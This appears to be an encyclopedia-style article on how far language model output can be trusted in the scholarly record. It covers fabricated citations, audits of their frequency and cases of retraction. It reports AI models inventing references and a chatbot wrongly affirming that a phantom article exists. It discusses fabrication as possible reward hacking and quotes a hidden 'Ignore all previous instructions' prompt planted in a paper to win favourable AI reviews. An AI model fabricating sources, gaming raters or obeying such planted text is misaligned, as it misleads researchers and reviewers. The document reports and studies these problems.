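# The epistemic standing of language model output in the scholarly record

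## What gives a text standing in the scholarly record?

The scholarly record is the published and preserved body of papers, preprints, books and datasets that later research cites and builds on. Since the early 2020s, some of its text has come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some of that text contains references to works that do not exist and claims that nobody checked. A text's epistemic standing is what its readers are entitled to believe on the basis of it, and on what grounds. Readers have long-standing habits for judging papers that a person wrote and signed, but they have not yet formed habits for judging model output, the text a language model produces in response to a written request (a prompt). Researchers, editors and philosophers disagree about which habits readers should form.

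### How a claim enters the record

The scholarly record has no sharp boundary. *The Evolving Scholarly Record* (Lavoie, Childress and colleagues, 2014), a report from the library organisation OCLC, calls it "the curated account of past scholarly endeavor" but concedes that a precise definition may be impossible. A publisher may count only what has passed through peer review and editing, while a library counts what it has collected for long-term use. The report's own scheme puts published outcomes at the centre, surrounded by material that comes before publication (methods, evidence and early discussion, including preprints) and after it (criticism, revision and reuse).

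Suppose a group of researchers runs a trial of a medicine, then writes and signs a manuscript making a claim about it. They may immediately post it on a preprint server, a public archive that posts papers after light screening and before peer review. They also send it to a journal, whose editor asks a few other specialists to judge whether the methods support the conclusions. These peer reviewers read the manuscript but seldom repeat the work. If the editor accepts the paper, the journal publishes it, indexes list it and libraries preserve it. Other researchers then cite it, using its claim as a step in their own arguments and referring readers to it for support. If somebody finds an error, the journal can correct or retract the paper, but the papers that already cite it remain in the record. New scholarly work usually builds on the existing record and then joins it, as Lavoie and colleagues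 point out, so a false claim in the record can become a premise for later work.

### Why researchers depend on one another's word

At nearly every step of this path somebody accepts a statement without checking it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in two papers that modern research could not work otherwise. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) takes as its main example a physics article, three and a half pages long, with 99 authors. The article measured how often a beam of high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five regional groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. One group, with about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on its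 share. At that rate the whole experiment comes to about 280 person-years, the total that *Contextual Trust* (2023), a study of philosophical theories of trust, reports from Hardwig's second paper.

No one on the team could have done this work alone or checked all of it. Hardwig wrote that many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. The experimentalists could not have revised the theory the result bore on, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

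Hardwig argued that a reader has good reasons to believe a claim if the reader has good reasons to believe that its author does. The reader's reasons are that the author carried out the inquiry and knows how to judge the result. They do not strengthen the case for the claim itself, which is exactly as good as the author's evidence. A chain of people who defer to one another therefore supports a claim only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Such chains also occur outside giant collaborations, and Hardwig called most footnotes that cite references "appeals to authority". He thought the horror at an exposed fraud was instructive because researchers must then admit how much of their own work rests on work they never verified.

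Hardwig's second paper, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), moved from the structure of the chain to the character of the people in it. *Contextual Trust* lists four traits an author must have for their word to give a reader good reasons. The author must be truthful, able to tell good reasons from bad ones in the field, careful in doing the work, and not misled about the limits of their own knowledge. Readers can rarely confirm all this about a stranger in another speciality. Hardwig concluded that a scientific community has "no alternative to trust". Kappel (2014) quotes this line in *Believing on Trust* but points out a gap in the argument. Somebody with solid grounds for thinking that a colleague has the evidence is reasoning from those grounds and hardly needs trust. Trust matters when such grounds are missing, and Kappel takes this to be the case Hardwig had in mind.

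Other philosophers object that a reader normally has indirect evidence, such as several reports that agree, signs of the informant's sincerity and competence, or the success of a field's past predictions. Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* presents this as the usual objection and gives Miller's reply, which is that scientists quite often announce discoveries on defective evidence, and that from outside these announcements look just like sound ones. On Miller's view, two readers can therefore have the same indirect evidence while only one of them gains knowledge, because the authors they rely on had different evidence.

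In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) argues that scientists depend on each other's reports but don't have to trust them. On this account, trusting a report means assuming that there are good reasons for it, while relying on it means assuming only that the colleague can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies in this sense on a hitter who misses more often than he hits. A scientist who merely relies on a report thinks it might be true, can act on it, and asks someone else when possible. This seems a fair description of how careful researchers treat a surprising result, and it requires less of the reader than Hardwig's account does. But Hardwig's four traits and Machery's "can and tries" both still require an informant who could have done the inquiry and means to report it honestly.

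### How a language model produces a reference

Model output looks like the reports these philosophers had in mind, but it is produced differently. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the main phase of training, the model processes a huge amount of text from web pages, books and papers. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its internal numbers are then adjusted to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the model computes these probabilities for the text so far, picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the process. A later phase, post-training, uses ratings and test scores to steer the model towards answers that people want. No step in this procedure involves looking up existing publications, unless a developer has connected the model to a list of them.

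References are easy to imitate because their form is so regular. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model replied with a correctly styled reference that gave four authors, a title, a journal, a volume, an issue and a page range. Some of the author names, the opening words of the title and the journal's name appear to come from separate genuine publications, and the other details are fictitious. A reference like this, to a work that does not exist, is called a fabricated citation, or in many sources a "hallucinated citation". *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit, notes that earlier research found the same pattern, with invented references often joining real authors to fictitious titles, which makes them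 hard to spot by eye.

Niimi then asked the model, without search access, for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics, and told it to leave blank any field it was unsure of. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some detail wrong, and 17 matched nothing. References to highly cited papers were more accurate. On a scale from 0 (no such paper) to 2 (all correct), those with more citations than the median of 818 averaged 1.245 and the others 0.725, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced records almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal names and page numbers, and hardly got years of publication right at all. The sample is small, the model is now old, and citation counts only approximate how often a record occurs in the training text. Still, one would expect this pattern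 from a program that reproduces text that occurred often in its training and fills in the rest with something likely.

There is a mathematical reason to expect such errors even from perfect training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing a valid statement with the seemingly easier job of telling valid statements from invalid ones. They use the model's own probabilities to do the sorting: a statement to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold counts as valid. They then prove that

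err ≥ 2 × err(sort) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err(sort) is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly in a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous, and δ, which the paper argues is small after pretraining, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. A model rarely gets spelling wrong because spelling follows patterns that it can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is absent from the training text, the model cannot sort the right date from the 364 wrong ones. |V|/|E| is also tiny in this case, so the lower bound on errors is high. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.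 Much of a reference is like a birthday, since no rule leads from a paper's title to its volume and page numbers.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether models also learn to fabricate citations because training rewards answers that look supported. According to the study, a fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who does not check it. If ignorance were the whole explanation, fabrication should depend only on how hard a reference is to produce. The study therefore compares versions of the same model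 from successive stages of training and includes questions for which no correct citation exists.

Many current assistants can search the web or a literature database. The model writes a query, other software runs it, and the results are added to the text that the model is continuing. The model can then copy a title that it would otherwise have had to reconstruct from training, but it still copies by producing likely tokens. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a database does not solve the problem by itself, because the model may still invent or corrupt details as it processes the search results. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues also covers models that search. Even with search, a text can contain unsupported claims, where the cited source exists but does not say what the text attributes to it. Someone has to read the source to find these,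 since an index can only confirm that it exists.

### Author, source or drafting tool

Disputes about model output often conflate three questions: whether a model may be an author, whether a writer may cite its output as a source, and whether its text may appear under a human name.

An author takes credit for a paper and also takes responsibility for it, by replying to critics, correcting errors and facing an inquiry if the data turn out to be false. Journals generally do not accept a model as an author. Citing model output raises a different problem, because the same prompt may produce a different reply later. An ordinary citation leads to a fixed text that anyone can consult, whereas a citation to model output leads at best to a saved transcript, which shows what the model wrote but not whether it was right.

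A named person vouches for a text by taking responsibility for its truth, usually by signing as its author. People have long signed text that ghostwriters drafted, so the origin of the words does not determine who is responsible for them.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Researchers report thermometer readings without listing the thermometer as an author, and they cite a colleague's private letter without making the colleague a co-author. A journal can likewise bar models from authorship and still print paragraphs that a model drafted.

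### Testimony, data and unverified draft

All three questions depend on what the output itself gives a reader reason to believe. Suppose a researcher asks a model to summarise what is known about a medicine, and the reply contains the sentence "Drug X halves relapse". A reader can treat that sentence in three ways.

Testimony is a statement that gives its hearer a reason to believe it because someone has asserted it. A reader who treats the sentence "Drug X halves relapse" as testimony may conclude that it is probably true without having seen a trial, as they might after hearing it from a pharmacologist. A contrary trial would overturn that conclusion, and so would learning that the source is often wrong on such matters. On Hardwig's account, someone earlier in the chain of testimony must also have the trial results.

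Data here are recorded output used as evidence about something, with the conditions of its production stated. Treated as data, the sentence lets the reader conclude that a particular model, in a particular version and on a particular date, gave this reply to this prompt. If the researcher repeats the prompt a hundred times and the sentence appears in seventy replies, that is a finding about the model, and perhaps about the text it learned from. To draw a conclusion about relapse, the researcher would need to measure separately how often such replies agree with the results of trials, much as an instrument has to be calibrated before its readings mean much.

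An unverified draft is text that gives no reason to believe its claims until someone has checked them. If the sentence about Drug X is treated this way, the reader may conclude nothing about the drug, not even that it probably works. The sentence is useful only for suggesting something worth looking up. The researcher has to find a trial, if there is one, and read what it measured, over what period and against what comparison. If the trial found that relapse fell by a third, the researcher writes that instead, cites the trial and signs the paper. The trial and the researcher's word then give the reader reason to believe the new sentence.

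## How many fabricated citations are in published work?

Two teams published large audits of reference lists in May 2026. One found 4,046 fabricated citations in just over three years of biomedical papers. The other estimated that 146,932 appeared in 2025 alone, in an archive of biomedical papers and three preprint servers. The totals differ mainly because the first team counted only the cases it could confirm individually, while the second estimated the full number. Both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024.

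### Counting confirmed cases

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported the smaller number in a research letter to *The Lancet*. They scanned the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they scanned 2,471,758 papers with 125,615,773 references. They checked only the references with a PubMed identifier, the number the medical index PubMed gives each paper it lists. This covered about 97.1 million references and left out the other 23%.

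Their software looked up each identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the citing paper, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes. When the two differed, a series of filters removed false alarms, partly by using AI to recognise harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Google Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex. It counted a reference as an ordinary error if it turned up under another identifier, and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

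In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated citation. In 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 one in 277. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 91% had one or two fabricated citations and 246 had three or more, including a paper on urinary surgery with 18 among its 30 references. Review articles, which doctors and guideline writers use as summaries of the evidence, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. In February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the study's researchers works.

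The team put its system's precision at 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it labelled as fabricated really were. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated citations that the system catches. Recall may well be low. PubMed has no number for a paper that does not exist, so a fabricated citation could enter this audit only if a person or software had attached a number to it anyway. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspected that publishers' matching software often does this by mistake, and that the most blatant inventions are among the 23% that the team left out. The reader had found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching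 reference lists for the placeholder authors "Doe J" and "Smith J".

### Estimating an excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked without identifiers. They took 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities), and from a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central.

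They checked only whether a work with the cited title exists. Software first extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from OpenAlex and a similar database, Semantic Scholar, allowing for small differences in wording. This found 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were web pages and other non-academic sources, or titles that the software had extracted badly. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed the non-academic sources, which cut the share without a match to 2.33%, and a second search with cleaned-up titles cut it to 1.54%. The last step was a search in Google Scholar, where a reference counted as found if there was a clear match or if several papers cited the same title. The remaining references were unmatched citations, meaning that an automated search cannot find them in any index. They may be fabricated, misprinted or merely obscure.

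Reference lists contained unmatched citations long before ChatGPT, because of formatting faults and works that no index covers. In all four collections their share stayed fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, and Zhao and colleagues used this level as a baseline. They then estimated the later increase with a regression. In simplified form,

h = u − b

where u is the unmatched share in a given month, b is the baseline, and h is the estimated share of fabricated citations. Suppose that 1.0% of a collection's references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.3% in some later month. The excess is 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million references. The method cannot tell which of the 13,000 unmatched citations in that million are the 3,000 fabricated ones.

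The estimates for August 2025 were:

| Collection | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated citations that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending these trends to the end of the year gives the 2025 total of 146,932. The PubMed Central number seems to be for the whole archive, since the 10% sample contains fewer than 300,000 references a month and 0.27% of that would be under 800. Nearly two-thirds of the August total therefore comes from scaling up a sample.

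The approach assumes that only fabrication raised the unmatched share after 2022. That assumption fails if AI tools reword the titles of genuine papers while formatting bibliographies, because the new titles might match nothing. Other errors lower the estimate. A real title with invented authors passes as a match. Under the rule for Google Scholar, a fabricated title also passes if enough authors have copied it from one another. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

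Fabricated citations are spread thinly across many papers, so readers cannot avoid most of them by skipping a few obviously bad papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. PubMed Central showed the same pattern, with rises of 1.4 and 0.02 points.

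Less experienced authors introduce fabricated citations more often. Zhao and colleagues compared papers with unmatched citations to papers from the same field and time, allowing for the chance that an unmatched citation was an ordinary error. Last authors on papers with fabricated citations had published 62.1% fewer papers up to 2022 than the comparison group in arXiv, 73.2% fewer in SSRN and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they were publishing nearly as many papers a year as the comparison group. Large teams had lower rates of fabricated citations than small teams and single authors.

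The names in the fabricated citations were 22.2% less likely than other cited names to belong to an identifiable researcher. Those that did tended to belong to prominent researchers, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable genuine references. Male names were also somewhat more common. The skew towards prominent researchers fits Niimi's finding that a model best reproduces what appears most often in its training text, where prominent authors' names are common. The genuine references in the same papers, which far outnumber the fabricated ones, also leaned towards prominent authors.

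### How many get past moderators and editors

arXiv's moderators do not check reference lists systematically, but they do turn away many of the worst papers. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in these were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But moderators accept most submissions, and the team estimated that 78.8% of fabricated citations still reached the site.

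To see what journals catch, the team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched citations and found that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained. The sample contains only preprints that a journal accepted, so it misses any fabricated citations that editors stopped by rejecting the paper, and there may be many of these. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells citation-checking software to publishers, says that it flags about ten times as many suspicious citations in submissions as in published work (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*).

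A journal's standing is only a rough guide to how many fabricated citations it publishes. In PubMed Central, the top tenth of journals by citation impact had clearly lower rates, and the bottom tenth had clearly higher ones. Among the journals in between, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### Why the two totals are so far apart

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but the rate of fabricated citations Zhao's found there is about 65 times the rate Topaz's team found. Topaz's team found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. Zhao's rate was 0.27%, or about one in 370.

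The gap is partly due to timing. The first rate is an average over more than three years, including 2023, when fabricated citations were rare, and the second is for August 2025. HealthDay gives a rate from the Lancet letter of 51.3 fabricated citations per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. The team checked about 39 references per paper, so this is about one reference in 7,700, which reduces the gap to a factor of 21. That factor is probably too low, because August came before that quarter and the rate was rising. The letter's figures for the whole of 2025 give roughly one reference in 12,500 and a factor of 34. The different periods therefore explain a factor of two or three, leaving a factor of somewhere between 20 and 35 unexplained.

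The rest of the difference must come from what each team counted. Topaz's team searched only among references with a PubMed identifier and then applied filters to avoid false accusations. Zhao's estimate covers references with and without identifiers, and it also includes the effect of anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022. Both estimates could be right. If 0.27% of all references are fabricated and nearly all of these lack an identifier, then about 1.2% of the references that Topaz's team left out would be fabricated, or one in 85. That is believable, because one would expect a reference to an invented paper to lack an identifier. Some of Zhao's excess may also be garbled references to real works.

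### Audits with a check by hand

Smaller audits help to choose between these explanations because people checked the suspicious references. For an article in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to examine a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn from five large publishers and all subjects. The company's software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, while 22 had genuine references and 13 were unclear. If the same rate (65 in 4,000, or 1.6%) held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them would contain an invalid reference. The rate is a minimum for the sample, because the journalists did not check a few hundred other publications that the software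 rated as having some risk of fabricated citations. It is about seven times the Lancet letter's rate for 2025, though some of that difference may come from fields outside medicine.

Computer scientists publish much of their work at peer-reviewed conferences, and several audits have looked for fabricated citations there. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, covered all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. They looked mainly at citations to arXiv and to the field's own online archive, where real papers are easy to find, and checked by hand the 2,950 papers that cited a title they could not match. They found at least one fabricated citation in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025 (2.59% of that year's papers). Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*,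 note that ACL's organisers later found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers accepted for the 2026 conference.

The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, and its staff confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) points out that this is about 1% of the papers, even though three to five experts had reviewed each one. According to *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), another audit, by Russinovich and colleagues, found at least two likely fabrications in roughly 5% of papers from NeurIPS and a computer security conference. The measured rate depends a lot on the software and on how much evidence the auditors require.

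In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) narrowed 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021 to the 464 most doubtful, then searched for each by hand. They confirmed 30 fabricated citations in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. The field's main symposium had 3 of these citations in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of its papers contained at least one. Of the 30, 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors, so Zhao's title search would have accepted them as genuine.

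The most thorough check of individual references is İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which examined the reference lists of 50 arXiv survey papers on language models and generative AI, posted between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated, compared with Zhao's estimate of 0.39% for arXiv. The sample is small and 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from two papers, so a different 50 papers might easily give a rate several times higher or lower. Still, it seems safest to treat the Lancet count as a minimum and Zhao's estimate as about the right order of magnitude, at least for computer science. The evidence for biomedicine is thinner, and a hand check of references without PubMed identifiers would be the most useful next step.

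### What automatic checks get wrong

İlter's study also shows how software can miscount fabricated citations. Its first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in the same 50 papers led to nothing. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter traced the problem to the software. It had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray characters broke valid identifiers, and it had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations that the first version classed as phantoms was a fabricated reference, and nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers that the software had failed to read.

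Using the papers' source files removed most of these errors, but the automatic search still put only five of the 13 fabrications in its categories for likely fakes. Nine of the 13 mixed details of real publications, like the reference that Niimi got from GPT-4.1. Two of these nine gave the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so anyone who followed the number would have found a real paper on the right subject. İlter added an automatic comparison of author names, but it caught only two of the nine.

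Badalova and Mayr tested five free checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which they knew to be fabricated or otherwise faulty. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. The tool with the fewest false alarms, HalluCiteChecker, flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 faulty ones. The three test documents may have been unusually hard to read. But if RefChecker's error rates held in general, and 0.27% of references were fabricated, only about one flag in 190 would point to a fabrication. This is why the better audits filter the flags in several rounds and then have people check the rest.

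Some false alarms come from errors in the databases. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose author names disagreed with the publisher's records, and the most common explanation (229 cases) was that the publisher's copy of the reference was wrong and the printed paper was right. Journalists at *Nature* found that works in regional journals and in languages other than English are also harder to confirm. Strict automatic screening could therefore disproportionately affect authors who cite them. None of these checks can find unsupported claims, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common than fabricated citations.

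### Whether language models are the cause

Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use in arXiv papers from the wording of their abstracts. Subfields with more AI use had more fabricated citations (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with stronger signs of AI use. This makes language models a likely cause of much of the rise, though hurried authors may both use AI more and check their references less.

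ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the steep rise in fabricated citations began about 18 months later. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors first used chatbots to polish their prose, and that fabricated citations spread once AI search tools and research assistants began to supply references as well. Topaz and colleagues pointed to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, but this cannot be the main reason, because Zhao's team saw the same delay in preprints, which appear almost at once. The rise continued to the end of Zhao's data, even as developers released models with better reasoning and search.

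Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause of any single case. Besides language models, they named deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals PubMed Central includes, and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as possible explanations. In one surgical journal, the same two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers from 2025 with 15 fabricated citations, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills can also use language models, so those two explanations overlap.

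Authors can also pick up a fabricated citation without using AI. Sakai and colleagues note that Google Scholar and reference managers may already contain invented entries, and that authors tend to trust them. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to an identical reference in the first version of an earlier preprint. Later versions of the preprint corrected it. Ansari thinks that a language model learned the reference from the uncorrected version, but a person could have copied it just as easily.

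## How did invented references get through, and what happened afterwards?

In most well-documented cases, the person who found the fabricated citation had no part in publishing the paper. Often it was a researcher who discovered that a stranger's paper credited them with work they had never done.

### Five cases

In early 2026, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies how to spot fabricated papers, received a Google Scholar alert about a citation in the *International Dental Journal*, in a paper on using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. According to Naddaf and Quill, the cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the reference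 in January on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. Brett Duane of Trinity College Dublin, one of the paper's three authors, said that they had used ChatGPT to help find references and had independently verified them all. He called this one "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" and said it had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. In March the journal corrected the paper to cite the real preprint.

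*Editors' Introduction* (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026) describes a similar complaint at *Disability Studies Quarterly*. Two weeks after an issue was published, a reader emailed to report being cited in an article for something they had not written. The editors then checked all 117 of the article's footnotes and found five more citations that looked fabricated. The author confirmed having used AI to generate a list of references to bolster the article's citations, although the journal already prohibited nearly all AI-generated content. The editors retracted the article and wrote to the six scholars it had falsely cited. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), one of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, praised the editor's care and said she suspected that most such citations never come to light.

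In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about attacks on academic freedom by its two editors, Anastasia Christou and Steve Lambert, and its deputy editor, Rosalind Latiner Raby. At least nine of the 31 references named non-existent articles, wrong journals or wrong authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. The editorial credited John Skrentny of the University of California, San Diego, with an article in the *Journal of Higher Education*, but he said he had never submitted anything there. It also paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but attributed the passage to a non-existent paper by Brendan Cantwell. Lambert declined to comment during the publisher's investigation, and the other two did not reply. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts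 editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026), Taylor & Francis asked the three to verify the references and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers did not resolve the concerns.

After a reader's tip in 2025, the news site Retraction Watch checked 18 of the 46 references in a Springer Nature textbook, *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*. Two-thirds of those checked did not exist or had substantial errors, according to *Book on Machine Learning Is Full of Made-Up Citations* (2025) on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The author, Govindakumar Madhavan, did not answer when asked whether he had used a language model, and said that it is hard to determine reliably whether text is AI-generated. Two weeks after the report, the publisher had taken the book offline and was preparing to put it back marked as retracted, according to Retraction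 Watch (2025). Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025) reports that the retraction notice listed 25 references the publisher could not verify.

Some papers also go to print with chatbot text in them, and Retraction Watch keeps a list. In one odd case the leftover text was an instruction written for a chatbot to read. Nick Brown, who investigates faulty research, found it in a preprint, where it was hidden in a figure in tiny type the same colour as the graph. It began "Ignore all previous instructions" and asked for a good review, in case a peer reviewer used a language model to assess the paper. The instruction was still there when *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published the article. The publisher has since retracted the paper, Retraction Watch reports.

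### Where somebody could have caught them

Authors are best placed to catch a fabricated citation because they have to open any source they intend to use. Following the DOI would have exposed the dental reference. The disability article, however, was already written when its author wanted references to support it, so the writing did not depend on reading them.

A co-author can catch an invented reference that the first writer missed. Both the dental paper and the education editorial had three authors, but people who write together often divide the work and take each other's word for the rest. Hardwig's physicists did the same. This works as long as someone in the group has the evidence, but nobody has it if a model supplied the reference and no one opened the source.

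Some journals now check references when a manuscript arrives. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published bibliographies, then checks those by hand. A check like this might well have stopped the textbook and the dental reference. It would have missed the disability article, whose author added all the false citations after the first round of peer review. An editor would have to recheck the reference list after each revision to catch those.

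Peer reviewers concentrate on a paper's methods, argument and contribution, and rarely check that every cited work exists, as the librarian Aaron Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay 2025). The editors who would normally send manuscripts out for review wrote the education editorial themselves.

Copy-editors could have caught the education editorial by clicking its links, many of which led to error pages. But copy-editors mainly check that references are consistently formatted, and the automated tools that some journals use mostly test formatting and whether DOIs work. Tay notes that a fabricated citation with no DOI would pass. *Disability Studies Quarterly* now requires a DOI link for every citation that has one, so that its copy-editors can check them easily. Glynn (2025), in *Guarding against artificial intelligence--hallucinated citations*, proposes that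 authors deposit the full text of the works they cite. That would also cover works without a DOI, but it would mean more work for honest authors, and copyright could prevent some deposits. Neither measure would have revealed the hidden instruction, which a copy-editor could hardly see, but software that extracts the text from figures might have.

The last step is indexing, when databases read the published reference list and link it to other works. For the dental paper, this was the first step that worked, because it produced the alert to Cabanac.

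### How a non-existent article collects citations

Indexing can also make a fabricated citation look real. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found papers citing "Education Governance and Datafication", an article supposedly by him and Nelli Piattoeva. The two have written on related subjects, but this article does not exist. Williamson traced its citations in a blog post, which Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarises. By the time Tay wrote about the case, Google Scholar listed 43 citations to the article.

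Tay explains how such an entry arises. A citation index collects papers, extracts their references, tries to match each reference to a work it already holds, and counts the matches. If Google Scholar cannot find a match, it may create an entry from the reference alone and label it "CITATION". The entry has a citation count but no abstract and usually no link to a text. Such entries are useful for genuine works that are not online, such as old printed books. Tay suspects that several papers must cite a work before Google Scholar creates an entry for it. Library software may then turn a reference to the work into what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request a copy.

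A researcher who searches for the title now finds an entry with dozens of citations, and may take it as proof that the article exists. Chatbots can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson article, it replied that the article existed and linked to a web page that merely cited it. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for another non-existent paper, supposedly from the ACL 2024 conference. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar seem not to create entries for works they cannot match, but they can wrongly credit a garbled reference to a real paper with a similar title.

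Tay thought that human error might have started the Williamson citations, since some of the citing papers seemed to date from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. A reader who followed up 41 of the citing works disagreed in a comment below the article. All 41 dated from the very end of 2023 or later, and nearly all were from 2025. The work with the 2021 date was probably mislabelled, since its journal's records indicated that it was submitted in 2025. The papers also cited at least 30 different versions of the reference. Nine were Routledge books with varying subtitles and years, and four were encyclopedia entries with different invented DOIs. Only three references were identical.

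So language models probably kept inventing similar references, which Google Scholar merged into one entry, and most of these authors probably did not copy from one another. This fits a later study of the same phantom article. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* reports the study's conclusion that such citations are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If that is right, correcting the first paper to cite the article would have done little to stop the others.

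### Correction, expression of concern or retraction

The *Lancet* audit found that publishers usually do nothing about a paper with fabricated citations. When publishers or authors do act, the least visible remedy is to replace the reference without telling readers. One of the papers that cited the Williamson article dropped the reference in a revised version on arXiv, but Google Scholar kept counting the citation.

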